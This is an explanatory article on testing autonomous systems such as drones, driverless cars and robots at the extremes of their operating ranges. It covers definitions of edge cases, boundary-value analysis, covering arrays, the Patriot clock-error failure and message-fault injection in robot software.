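# Edge-case testing of autonomous systems at the extremes of their operating range, in the laboratory and in the field

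## What counts as an edge case

Edge-case testing means checking how a machine or program behaves when a measurable operating condition, such as speed, temperature, rainfall, running time or input length, is at its minimum or maximum. It matters for autonomous systems (delivery drones, driverless cars, robots, AI programs that carry out tasks unaided) because often no person is at the controls to notice that something has gone wrong. Engineers, standards bodies and the people who train driving software use the term "edge case" to mean different things, and a test plan that covers one meaning can miss the others.

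### A drone and its limits

The FlyCart 100 is a cargo drone from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. According to DJI's *Specs*, it can take off weighing up to 170 kg, take off and land in winds of up to 12 m/s, operate at air temperatures from −20 to 40 °C, and fly for 14 minutes on two batteries at a take-off weight of 149.9 kg. Weight, wind, temperature and flight time are operating parameters, which are measurable quantities that describe a system's input, its state or its surroundings.

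DJI got the 14-minute flight time with a new, fully charged battery, at sea level, at 25 °C, in still air, flying at the best constant speed until the charge reached zero. An operator who flies at −20 °C in a 12 m/s wind is within every limit on the list but has no figure for how long the drone will stay up. The drone can reach 6,000 m above sea level only without a payload, because the weight it can lift falls as the take-off site gets higher.

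A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center trace the idea to the car industry and note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency now uses a similar definition for any AI-based system. They divide an ODD into a taxonomy (the parameters and their ranges) and an ontology (the relations between the parameters). For instance, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. DJI's list is nearly all taxonomy, with a few relations in the notes. That is probably typical, because ranges are easier to specify than relations. Christensen and colleagues consider some relations almost impossible to write down in advance, especially those involving something as complicated as the weather.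 A stated ODD is therefore an approximation, and two engineers could define it differently for the same machine.

A stated limit also differs from the point at which the machine fails. Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel (2025, *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook*) measured the failure point of several small drones under a US Army contract. They flew each drone in front of a wind generator and asked the operator to keep a ground target in the camera's view for five seconds at each of four headings to the wind. Each heading scored 25% if the drone held it by itself and 12.5% if the operator had to make corrections. They then raised the wind speed by 5 mph and repeated the test.

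The Parrot ANAFI USA and the Skydio X2D both scored 100% at 20 mph, 87.5% at 25 mph (one heading needed the operator's help) and 0% at 30 mph, but their makers state different wind limits. Parrot's *Technical specifications* give a maximum of 14.7 m/s (about 33 mph), so the Parrot failed below its stated limit. Skydio gives 23 mph for the X2D, which still held position at 25 mph.

There is not enough evidence to conclude that Parrot exaggerates and Skydio is modest. Parrot lists the same 14.7 m/s as the drone's top horizontal speed, so in a wind of that strength the aircraft would have to fly at full speed just to stay over one spot. It might well stay in the air and under control in a wind that ruins its view of a target. A failure point depends on the pass/fail rule the tester uses to judge a run, and Parrot does not state the rule behind its number. The wind speed steps are also coarse,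 so the real threshold for both drones could be anywhere between 25 and 30 mph.

Regulators address the gap between limit and failure by requiring a margin. In its *Airworthiness Criteria* (Federal Register, 2024) for Wing's Hummingbird, a delivery drone weighing about 15 pounds, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a demonstration at least 5% above the maximum weight, with no loss of control or of the flight. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that 5% of 15 pounds is three quarters of a pound, and asked for a double-digit percentage. The FAA replied that historical data supported 5% as the minimum.

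### Three definitions that part company

In the ordinary engineering sense, an edge case is a situation in which one operating parameter is at or near an extreme value, and a corner case is one in which two or more are at extremes together. The terms come from geometry. If you plot a drone's weight on one axis and the wind speed on the other, the permitted conditions roughly fill a rectangle, although relations between the parameters rule out some combinations. A FlyCart at 170 kg is on an edge of that rectangle in still air and in a corner in a 12 m/s wind. The FAA's criteria for the Hummingbird cover both kinds of case. They list thirteen conditions that flight tests must address, including weight, wind, air temperature, flight duration and the number of aircraft per pilot, and also require testing of the most adverse combinations.

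*Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body BSI's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines an edge case as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". BSI's *Corner case* (2020) applies the same idea of rarity to combinations of two or more values.

A condition can be extreme without being rare, or rare without being extreme. A delivery drone may leave its base at full weight on every flight, which makes the maximum its most common condition. In a warehouse that normally ships only 1 kg and 5 kg parcels, a 3 kg parcel is rare even though it is in the middle of the range. In January 2020, BSI defined an edge case as a scenario in which "extreme or rare conditions" challenge the system's capabilities. By June of that year, it had dropped both the word "extreme" and the requirement that the conditions challenge the system, so under the current wording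 an edge case need not give the system any trouble.

"Rare" also needs a reference point, and Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no agreed definition in the literature on automated vehicles. They quote an earlier definition by the safety engineer Phil Koopman and co-workers, which counts a situation as rare if the designers have not provided for it but it will occur often enough across a full-sized fleet to be a problem. Most drivers will never encounter something that happens once in a million miles, but a fleet that covers a million miles a day should expect it daily. Koopman and co-workers accepted the slightly odd consequence that an edge case stops being one as soon as somebody deals with it.

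Rahmani and colleagues also quote a revised definition by Vater and co-workers. It adds "novel" situations, which do not stay rare for long, such as the arrival of electric scooters. It also requires an edge case to be a boundary case of one parameter, which restores much of the term's engineering meaning. Rahmani and colleagues report that researchers use "edge case" and "corner case" interchangeably in practice, so their review covers work under either name.

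Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (July 2026) defines edge cases relative to the training data rather than the road. Driving software now relies on machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from many examples and then acts on them. For such a system, Koopman argues, a useful definition of an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data or missing from it. This includes rare objects and events, as well as common things that happened to be absent where the company collected its data, such as heavy parkas in summer or an ice cream truck in winter.

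Defining an edge case as a gap in training has a practical motive. Koopman complains that companies call an embarrassing incident an "edge case" to dismiss it as a freak event. Under this definition, they can't use the term as an excuse, because it doesn't matter whether the situation was rare for anyone else.

This definition is close to circular. Koopman holds that, unless equipment is defective, a driverless car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, and acknowledges that some people will object. The objection is reasonable, because on that reading calling a failure an edge case does not help explain or predict it. The definition is also hard for outside testers to apply. Anyone can read a wind limit off a data sheet and test it, but finding the gaps in a training set requires access to the training set, which outside testers seldom have. From here on, "edge case" without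 qualification has the engineering sense of an extreme value of one parameter.

### Inputs from outside the distribution

Koopman's definition relies on the term "out-of-distribution", which describes an input from conditions whose statistics differ from those of the training data. Rain is out-of-distribution for software trained only on sunny days, because the camera images look different and the car handles differently.

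Koopman illustrates this with a chart on which the training data form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days, and two new points fall outside both. Point A lies between the clusters and might be a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles. The software has no category for damp, so it may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. Point B lies far from both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, for which the training data are no help.

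The formula that Christensen and colleagues use for a related purpose, working out an ODD from recorded data, helps to put numbers on the two points. Each recorded example gets a bell-shaped zone of influence. At a distance *d* from the example, measured in widths of the bell, its influence is exp(−*d*²/2), which is 1 at the example itself and falls towards 0 further away. The influences α₁, α₂ and so on combine into a single score:

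α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

A point counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose there are only two examples, one dry road and one wet, four widths apart. A damp road halfway between them is two widths from each. Each example contributes exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the combined score is 1 − 0.865², or about 0.25. A frozen road four widths beyond the wet example, away from the dry one, scores about 0.0003. Any sensible threshold excludes the frozen road, but the damp road is inside if the threshold is 0.2 and outside if it is 0.3. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-out examples and a documented limit on wrongly excluding good ones, so whether a point like the damp road falls inside depends partly on how much error someone was willing to accept.

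Christensen and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for samples that lie outside the ODD, but Koopman treats being out-of-distribution and being outside the ODD as separate matters. The ODD is the maker's statement of where the system should work, while the training distribution depends on what data the maker happened to collect. A company can declare that its cars handle all weather above freezing and still have no damp roads in its training data. A damp road is then inside the ODD but out-of-distribution. This is worse than a frozen road, which is outside the ODD, because nothing in the declared limits would keep the car off the damp road.

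Koopman adds that some conditions are missing from the data because they are rare, and that collecting more data fills these gaps only slowly. For example, a dry road can be slippery because of spilled oil or sand. Such a road belongs to the distribution that the dry-day data are supposed to represent, but nobody happened to record one. There are many such conditions, each improbable but together too frequent to ignore, a pattern that statisticians call a heavy tail.

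### Five hard examples

The definitions disagree most visibly on particular cases.

| Situation | Extreme value of one parameter? | Rare but plausible value of one parameter? | Under-represented in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker at full volume | Yes | No, people turn speakers up all the time | Does not apply: there are no training data |
| Frozen road | Yes, for tyre grip | Depends on the climate | Yes, if the data come from warm places |
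| Damp road | No | No | Yes, if the data hold only dry and wet days |
| Pedestrian in a yellow raincoat | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the data come from fair weather |
| Stop sign in a worker's hand | No | No, a corner case at most | Yes, if the combination is missing |

A loudspeaker that distorts at full volume is the textbook edge case, but it fits comfortably only under the engineering definition, which requires a parameter at the extreme of its range. A frozen road can also meet that definition, but only if the tester has thought of the right parameter. An air temperature of −1 °C is unremarkable in a range that extends down to −20 °C, while the same road is at the very bottom of the range for tyre grip.

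A damp road is in the middle of the wetness range, so a tester who got good results on a dry track and a flooded one would have no reason to suspect trouble in between.

The raincoat example describes a real failure, or something close to one. Koopman's team found that an early perception system, the part of the software that identifies objects from sensor data, had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, probably because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Even if colour were treated as an operating parameter, yellow would not be at an extreme, because it sits near the middle of the visible spectrum.

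The stop sign is harder still, because any good training set already contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the sign, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns it round to "slow". The difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. High-visibility clothing is a clue, and so are roadworks, though they may be out of sight round a corner. A car could make this mistake in daylight, on a dry road, at walking pace.

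In January 2020, BSI defined a corner case as a set of values that are each within the system's capabilities but together make a rare condition that challenges it. BSI has since dropped this definition, but it fits the case of the worker with the sign best. A tester who takes "corner" to mean several values at their maximum at once would never construct that case.

Incidents involving Amazon's MK30 delivery drone suggest that such failures are not confined to cars. The MK30 carries up to 5 pounds, cruises at up to 73 mph and flies no higher than 400 feet. As the aviation magazine FLYING reported in *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, two MK30s hit the same crane boom in Arizona in October 2025, one shortly after the other. The first drone's last reported altitude was about 200 feet, which was its planned altitude and half its maximum. The next month, another MK30 clipped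 an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. Neither account mentions a parameter near its limit.

In an earlier case, two MK30s crashed in December 2024 because of false altitude readings while Amazon was testing a software upgrade at its range in Oregon. According to FLYING, the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that there had been no rain in the area that day. Bloomberg had reported that rain interfered with the sensors, which made an extreme condition seem the obvious cause.

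Testing at the extremes is still useful. The wind trials cheaply found thresholds that the makers' data sheets did not predict. But a machine can pass at both ends of every listed parameter and still fail at a value in between, under a combination of ordinary conditions, or because of a quantity nobody listed. Testing the extremes is one part of validation, the broader process of establishing that a system is fit for its intended use.

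### Four places to look

Evidence about any of these failures comes from four settings. In a simulation, software replaces the surroundings and often the machine. In a laboratory trial, the real system runs under conditions that the tester sets and can repeat. The wind tests by Norton and colleagues count as laboratory trials because the testers controlled the wind, even though the tests took place outdoors inside a net. In a field trial, the real system runs in surroundings like those of its intended use, which the tester does not fully control. The FAA, for example, required Wing to fly routes representative of its planned deliveries. The fourth setting is service, meaning ordinary operation after release, which sometimes reveals parameters that nobody had listed. Amazon, for example, paused its deliveries in January 2025 over concerns that dust was disturbing the MK30's altitude sensors,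 a problem it had discovered by flying in the Arizona desert.

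## Testing at minimum and maximum values, singly and in combination

Software engineers test extremes with a standard method called boundary-value analysis, which is useful because programmers make many of their mistakes at the ends of a range. A programmer may write "less than" where the specification has "less than or equal to", or count from one instead of zero, and the program then works for nearly every input but fails at the limit or one step away from it. In the handbook *Verification, Validation, and Testing of Engineered Systems*, Engel recommends the method for machines that contain software as well as for pure software, but warns that it cannot validate a system completely.

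### From a stated limit to a test

Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and used an imaginary robot waiter to explain the theory. One of the robot's requirements is a top speed of 0.8 m/s. A tester could turn that requirement into tests in four steps:

1. Choose a parameter. Here it is the speed that the navigation software requests from the wheels.
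2. Find its limits, which are 0 and 0.8 m/s.
3. Pick values at each limit, just inside it and just outside it. With a step of 0.01 m/s, these are −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 m/s. One ordinary value, say 0.40 m/s, completes the set.
4. State a pass/fail rule. The measured speed must never exceed 0.8 m/s, and the robot must carry out any permitted request. Without the second half of the rule, a robot that never moved would pass every test.

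The value just below zero is worth testing because the tester has to decide whether the robot may drive backwards, and whether the speed limit applies when it does. The requirement doesn't cover either question.

Defining the pass/fail rule is often the hard part. Chur and colleagues point out that robots work in continuous, highly variable surroundings, which makes it difficult to derive corner cases systematically and to specify the right behaviour in them. It is easy to agree on how a robot waiter should handle a request for 0.81 m/s, but less obvious what it should do when it is carrying hot soup at full speed and a child runs out in front of it.

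When there are several parameters, the tester usually pushes them to their limits one at a time and leaves the others at ordinary values. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the single-fault assumption that failures rarely need two things to go wrong at once. Neate's *Boundary Value Analysis* gives the number of tests required. Testing each of *n* parameters at four values at or just inside its limits, plus one test with every parameter at an ordinary value, takes 4*n* + 1 tests. Adding two values per parameter, just outside the limits, brings the total to 6*n* + 1. A tester who rejects the assumption has to run every combination of each parameter's five or seven values, including the ordinary one.

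| Values tested | Formula | *n* = 3 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At and just inside the limits, one parameter at a time | 4*n* + 1 | 13 | 41 |
| The same, plus just outside the limits | 6*n* + 1 | 19 | 61 |
| Every combination of five values | 5ⁿ | 125 | 9,765,625 |
| Every combination of seven values | 7ⁿ | 343 | 282,475,249 |

At one minute per test, the 41 tests take less than an hour and the 9.8 million take more than 18 years. According to York University's lecture slides *Boundary Value Testing*, the extra effort is probably not worthwhile even where it is feasible, because most of the added tests have little power to find bugs. The slides recommend tests based on the tester's intuition instead.

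In a classic teaching example, Neate applies the method to a program that takes a date between 1812 and 2012 and returns the next day's date. The test values for the day are 1, 2, 15, 30 and 31, so none of the 13 basic tests or the 125 combinations falls on 28 or 29 February. A program with no leap-year rule would pass them all, although a person asked to break the program would probably try 29 February first.

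The method fails here because it treats the parameters as independent, while the largest valid day depends on the month and the year.

### Six tests instead of 1,024

A covering array is a compromise between testing one parameter at a time and testing every combination. It is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any two parameters (or any three, or four) appears at least once. The list can be short because a single test of ten parameters covers 45 pairs of values.

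In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), five tests cover every pair of values of four two-valued parameters. For ten two-valued parameters, six tests are enough, while testing every combination would take 1,024. The following array applies this method to an imaginary delivery drone, with 0 for the minimum of each parameter and 1 for the maximum.

| Parameter | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
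|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind speed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Air temperature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Altitude | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rainfall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Daylight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flight time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Battery age | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from pilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drones per pilot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

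*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* traces the construction to Katona, Kleitman and Spencer. Each parameter is 0 in the first test and 1 in three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose those three tests, so there is room for ten parameters.

This works because any two rows contain all four combinations of 0 and 1. Both rows are 0 in Test 1. Each has three 1s in the remaining five tests, and since three plus three is more than five, both must be 1 in at least one test. The rows differ but have the same number of 1s, so there is also a test in which the first row is 1 and the second is 0, and another in which the first is 0 and the second is 1.

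Six tests cannot cover every combination of values for three parameters, because there are eight. Payload, wind and temperature appear together as 000, 111, 111, 100, 010 and 001. The combination 110 is missing, so the drone never flies with a full payload in the strongest wind at the lowest temperature, a test many engineers would have run first. Covering every three-parameter combination takes more tests, but not many more. LogiGear Magazine prints an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of ten two-valued parameters.

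According to NIST, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any *t* parameters is roughly proportional to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of parameters and *v* is the number of values each can take. Adding parameters therefore increases the number of tests only slowly, and NIST has built test sets for more than 2,000 of them. The number grows much faster with *v*, and NIST advises keeping *v* below about ten. If the drone's tester wanted all five boundary values for each of the ten parameters, covering every pair of values would take at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 combinations. In practice it might take two or three times that many, compared with 9.8 million tests to cover every combination of all ten parameters.

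Some tests in an array may be impossible to run. Tests 2 and 4 combine a full payload with the greatest altitude, but DJI's FlyCart can reach its greatest altitude only without a payload. The tester has to replace such tests with feasible ones that still cover the other pairs of values.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether testing values in pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a real failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted these conditions in records of past failures. A microwave oven failure that occurs only when the power is on "high" and the timer is at 20 minutes requires two conditions.

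One set of records covered 15 years of medical device recalls. Of the 342 recalls that involved software, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure, and testing all pairs of conditions would have found the flaw in 97% of these. Only three of the failures required more than two conditions, and the most complex required four. In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. Kuhn and colleagues also reviewed 329 error reports from a NASA system for handling scientific data. No failure in any of the records required more than six conditions.

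NIST uses the example of a medical ventilator with a fault that appeared only when the altitude setting was 0 and the flow rate, which NIST calls a volume, was below 2.2 litres per minute. Basic boundary-value analysis would have tested zero altitude with an ordinary flow and minimal flow at an ordinary altitude, and the ventilator would have passed both tests. A pairwise covering array would have found the fault, as long as one of the chosen flow values was below 2.2.

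The closest thing to an autonomous system in these records is the Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the bugs that led to incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and in the interfaces to other software.

NIST currently advises covering combinations of four to six parameters, because no failure it has studied involved more than six. That figure may be too low, because it is based on failures that somebody noticed, reproduced and wrote down clearly, and a fault that needs nine conditions is unlikely to be among them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that there is no guarantee of finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to software whose parameters have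 a few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events, whereas a robot's behaviour nearly always does.

Encouragingly, the researchers did not find that bugs in released products were harder to trigger than bugs in software still under development. They had expected a difference because the easy bugs should already have been removed before release. A single extreme value triggered some of the most famous failures. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity exceeded anything its predecessor had reached, and a zero in one database field brought down the network of the warship USS Yorktown.

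### A maximum nobody had set

Testers can miss an extreme value of something they don't think of as a parameter, such as how long a system has been running. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, traced the failure to a rounding error that grew with running time.

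After the Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and ignores everything outside a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds with 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a little time for every tick. GAO puts the total error at 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, which is about 0.000000095 seconds for each of the 3.6 million ticks.

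| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 m/s, somewhat faster than the 3,750 mph (about 1,680 m/s) it quotes for a Scud, but the pattern is the same at either speed.

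Israeli users had measured a shift of 20% after 8 hours, and the Patriot loses its target when the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, the system would lose its target after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The system at Dhahran had been running for 100 hours.

The Patriot's designers meant it to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. The Scud was two and a half times as fast. The failure was a corner case because running time and target speed were both far beyond what the system was designed for. Against a target at 1,500 mph, the gate would have taken about 50 hours to shift as far as it did in 20 hours against a Scud.

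A test plan based on stated limits would probably have missed the error, because the few hours of use were an expectation about soldiers' behavior that the software didn't enforce. Neate notes that where a parameter has no explicit limit, the tester has to invent one. Even with a cautious limit of 8 hours, the system would have passed if the rule had been "the system tracks the target". A tester who recorded the size of the shift would have seen it grow linearly and could have calculated the 20-hour limit from a shorter run.

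The US Army had the Israeli measurements two weeks before the attack. According to GAO, officials assumed that other users were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time, and they did not use the data to calculate when the system would become ineffective. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Corrected software arrived at Dhahran the day after the attack, and the Army later ran an endurance test.

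### Bad values in live messages

Extreme values can also arise inside a robot. Separate programs for sensing, mapping, planning and steering send one another messages, and a faulty sensor or a careless calculation can put an extreme value into any of these messages. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), a tool that inserts such values deliberately. Over five years, the team used it on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles for land, sea and air.

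ASTAA works mainly by altering messages while the robot is running. The tester first describes the system's messages and its safety rules, such as "the robot must not move while the emergency stop is on". ASTAA then generates tests, each a list of instructions of the form "in every message of this type, between these two times, replace this field with this value". The values come from a dictionary of values known to cause failures, such as the largest possible integer or "not a number" (NaN), the result a computer gives for an undefined calculation like zero divided by zero. During the test, ASTAA checks for crashes, programs that stop responding and broken safety rules. Where possible, it then reduces the recorded messages to the few needed to reproduce the failure.

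Robots work by feedback, so they need to be tested by changing one field and letting all the other messages through. A program that steers a robot compares each command with the movement that follows, so a set of invented messages usually fails to bring the robot to a state worth testing. When the tester changes only one field, the robot starts up normally and reaches such a state before it receives the bad value.

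Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. Of the 133 bugs they could classify by their dependence on other messages, 74 appeared only when normal messages came before or after the bad one. Of these, 36 needed earlier messages to get the robot into the right state, 14 needed later ones for the damage to show, and 24 needed both. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs, and another 22% needed several bad fields in one message.

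The 42% counts only the values that the tester had to change, so it is weaker support for Kuhn's finding that failures need few conditions than it first appears. When Hutchison and colleagues counted everything that had to be true for a failure, including the normal values in other fields, they often found 10 to 14 conditions, well above NIST's maximum of six. ASTAA hit such combinations because the running robot supplied most of the conditions, whereas messages built from scratch using a covering array would be unlikely to hit them.

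About 69% of the bugs showed up as crashes or as programs that stopped responding, partly because many of the systems came without written safety rules. Without such rules, ASTAA could recognise only crashes and hangs as failures. In one system that did have them, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or a hang.

Two of the bugs made speed limits ineffective. One unmanned vehicle's software compared its speed with the limit but didn't account for speed being negative in reverse. With a limit of 5, a speed of −20 counted as below the limit, so the check never triggered. The requirement for the robot waiter has the same gap, and a test just below zero would expose it.

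The other robot's software also checked whether the speed was above the limit, and ASTAA gave it NaN as the current speed. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the software never detected that the robot was too fast, and the robot sped up indefinitely. If the programmer had instead let the robot accelerate only when its speed was confirmed to be below the limit, the same NaN would have prevented it from accelerating. Boundary-value analysis would not have produced this test, because NaN is neither inside nor outside the range of speeds.

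Hutchison and colleagues judged that simple checks on individual values would have prevented 58 of these bugs, and that simple checks for consistency between values would have prevented another 40. They judged that neither would have prevented the remaining 14.

It was hard to get developers to add the checks. ASTAA found that one robot arm accepted negative angles of any size, which could make it hit its own base. The developers dismissed such an input as implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident on the real robot and badly damaged an expensive gripper or tool at the end of the arm.

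Hutchison and colleagues had no data to compare these bugs with those found by other kinds of test, so their study cannot show whether ASTAA did better than ordinary testing would have. Most of the systems were also research prototypes or early versions. Still, the study shows that one bad number could make real robots fail, including some built for industry or defence.

Two years later, much the same group found a bug that a dictionary of extreme values would have missed. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, started from a crash in one component of a wheeled robot called Husky and worked backwards to find which external instructions could cause it. They found that the crash could be caused by a valid destination in a narrow strip near the lower edge of the map, with *x* between −100 and 100 and *y* between −100 and −80. They estimated that random testing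 would need about 60,000 attempts for a 90% chance of hitting the strip, or a chance of about 1 in 26,000 per attempt. They had to change Husky's code slightly for the demonstration because the original did not use the messages concerned, so the bug could not have occurred in the robot as sold.

### Recent robots, old mistakes

Some robots still mishandled extreme numbers in tests from the past year. *AgriSense* (2026) describes software for a greenhouse robot that treats plants. In tests, the component that checks incoming data before the rest of the system uses them rejected all 52 inputs that were missing, out of date or out of sync with one another, but accepted all 64 that contained extreme or non-finite values. A separate check in the robot's controller rejected all 90 injected faults, including out-of-range and non-finite commands.

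A tester who saw only the first component's perfect score on missing data might have concluded that the robot was safe from bad input. All of these were software tests with a simulated robot, and most of the faults occurred one at a time.

*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports a bug in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, that occurs at values in the middle of their range. ArduPilot accepts latitude 0, longitude 0 as a valid place to set down a payload, but a later part of the program treats those coordinates as a missing location, and the drone sets the payload down wherever it is. Latitude runs from −90 to 90 degrees and longitude from −180 to 180, so boundary-value analysis would use zero as the ordinary value. Experienced testers try zero anyway, because programmers often use it to mean "nothing".

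The maximum can also be more dangerous than the minimum, even when the minimum is the main concern. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested the software of a self-driving shunting locomotive in simulation. They placed cubes on or near the track and increased the edge length from 0 to 3 m in 0.5 m steps, for 56 runs in all. The smallest cube, 0.5 m, corresponds to the smallest object such a system has to recognise, and the largest is roughly the size of a freight wagon.

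The locomotive's obstacle-detection software detected small cubes, but it detected cubes of about 2 m only intermittently and missed those of 2.5 and 3 m. Because of its settings, the algorithm that groups laser measurements into objects failed to group the points from a large surface. No machine learning was involved. A test plan that concentrated on small obstacles, though seemingly sensible, would have approved a locomotive that could run into a wagon.

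A test can raise two parameters in steps and combine their levels. *RoboVAST* (2026) tests the navigation of a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled research robot, by discarding 0, 5, 10 or 15% of the messages from its laser scanner and adding one of four levels of noise to the measurements. The 16 combinations are few enough to run in full. A run fails if the robot's errors in estimating its position add up to more than 0.3 m, the robot's diameter. Because these errors accumulate, a long run can fail where a short one with equally good navigation would pass, so the results also depend on route length.

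### When behaviour changes somewhere in the middle

Boundary-value analysis assumes that a program treats all values between two limits alike. That is reasonable if a programmer has written one rule for the whole range, because a test at 0.79 m/s is then good evidence of how the program behaves at 0.5 m/s. Software that has learned from examples contains no such rule. Its behaviour depends on where in the range the examples fell, and it can change at any value, including one with no engineering significance, as in the damp road example discussed earlier.

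Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects to combination tests of learned components for another reason. Such components always make some mistakes, so a single failure proves little. A failure rate is more informative, but it depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock's example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if the numbers are reversed. At Germany's ratio of roughly four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%. A covering array includes every pair of values, whether the pair occurs daily or once in ten years, so the share of its tests that a system passes does not estimate how often the system will succeed in operation.

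Tests at extreme and combined values remain useful for finding faults in learned components, although their pass rate does not measure reliability. Testers often want to find faults rather than estimate failure rates, and a locomotive that fails to detect a wagon has a fault worth fixing regardless of how the test cases were weighted.

Instead of testing at the limits that the maker states, a tester can look for the points at which behaviour changes. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, borrowed the idea of a derivative from calculus to do this. For two inputs *a* and *b*, and a program *P*, the measure is

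change in output ÷ change in input = d(*P*(*a*), *P*(*b*)) ÷ d(*a*, *b*)

where d is some measure of distance. Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?* gives the example of a shop that delivers free of charge on orders of ¥100 or more. Suppose that it charges ¥20 for smaller orders. Between orders of ¥98 and ¥99, the charge does not change and the quotient is 0. Between ¥99 and ¥100, it is 20 ÷ 1 = 20. A search program that looks for pairs of inputs with a high quotient will find the boundary without being told where it is.

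Many programs produce text or images, which can't be subtracted, so the tester has to choose another way to measure the distance between two outputs. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) suggests a quickly computed measure during the search, such as the difference in length between two texts, and a finer one afterwards, based on how well the two outputs compress together.

A high quotient is not necessarily a fault, since the shop's charge is supposed to change at ¥100. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) therefore defines boundary testing as comparing the boundaries people expect with those the program has. Any unexpected or missing boundary needs an explanation. For driving software, a tester could increase the wetness of a simulated road in small steps and record the braking distance the software allows for. A sudden jump halfway between dry and wet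 would reveal the problem with damp roads, even though nobody had named them as a risk.

Once a tester has one value that passes and one that fails, repeated halving finds the change quickly. The locomotive detected a cube of 1.5 m and missed one of 2.5 m. Seven halvings would narrow that 1 m gap to less than 1 cm, while testing in steps of 1 cm could take 100 tests. But halving assumes that there is only one change and that the same test always gives the same result. It cannot start in the damp-road case, where both ends of the range pass, and it would be unreliable for the locomotive at about 2 m, where detection is intermittent. In these cases the tester needs to scan the whole range first, with several runs at each value. Step-stress tests are a similar procedure for hardware, in which temperature or vibration is raised in stages until the part breaks.

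*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) measures how often driving software tries to go through a corridor in the simulator CARLA as the corridor is narrowed from test to test until it is completely closed. One driving agent, TFv6, has a clear minimum width below which it does not try to go through. In one run with the corridor closed, another agent, BridgeDrive, continued past the blockage and touched it on the way.

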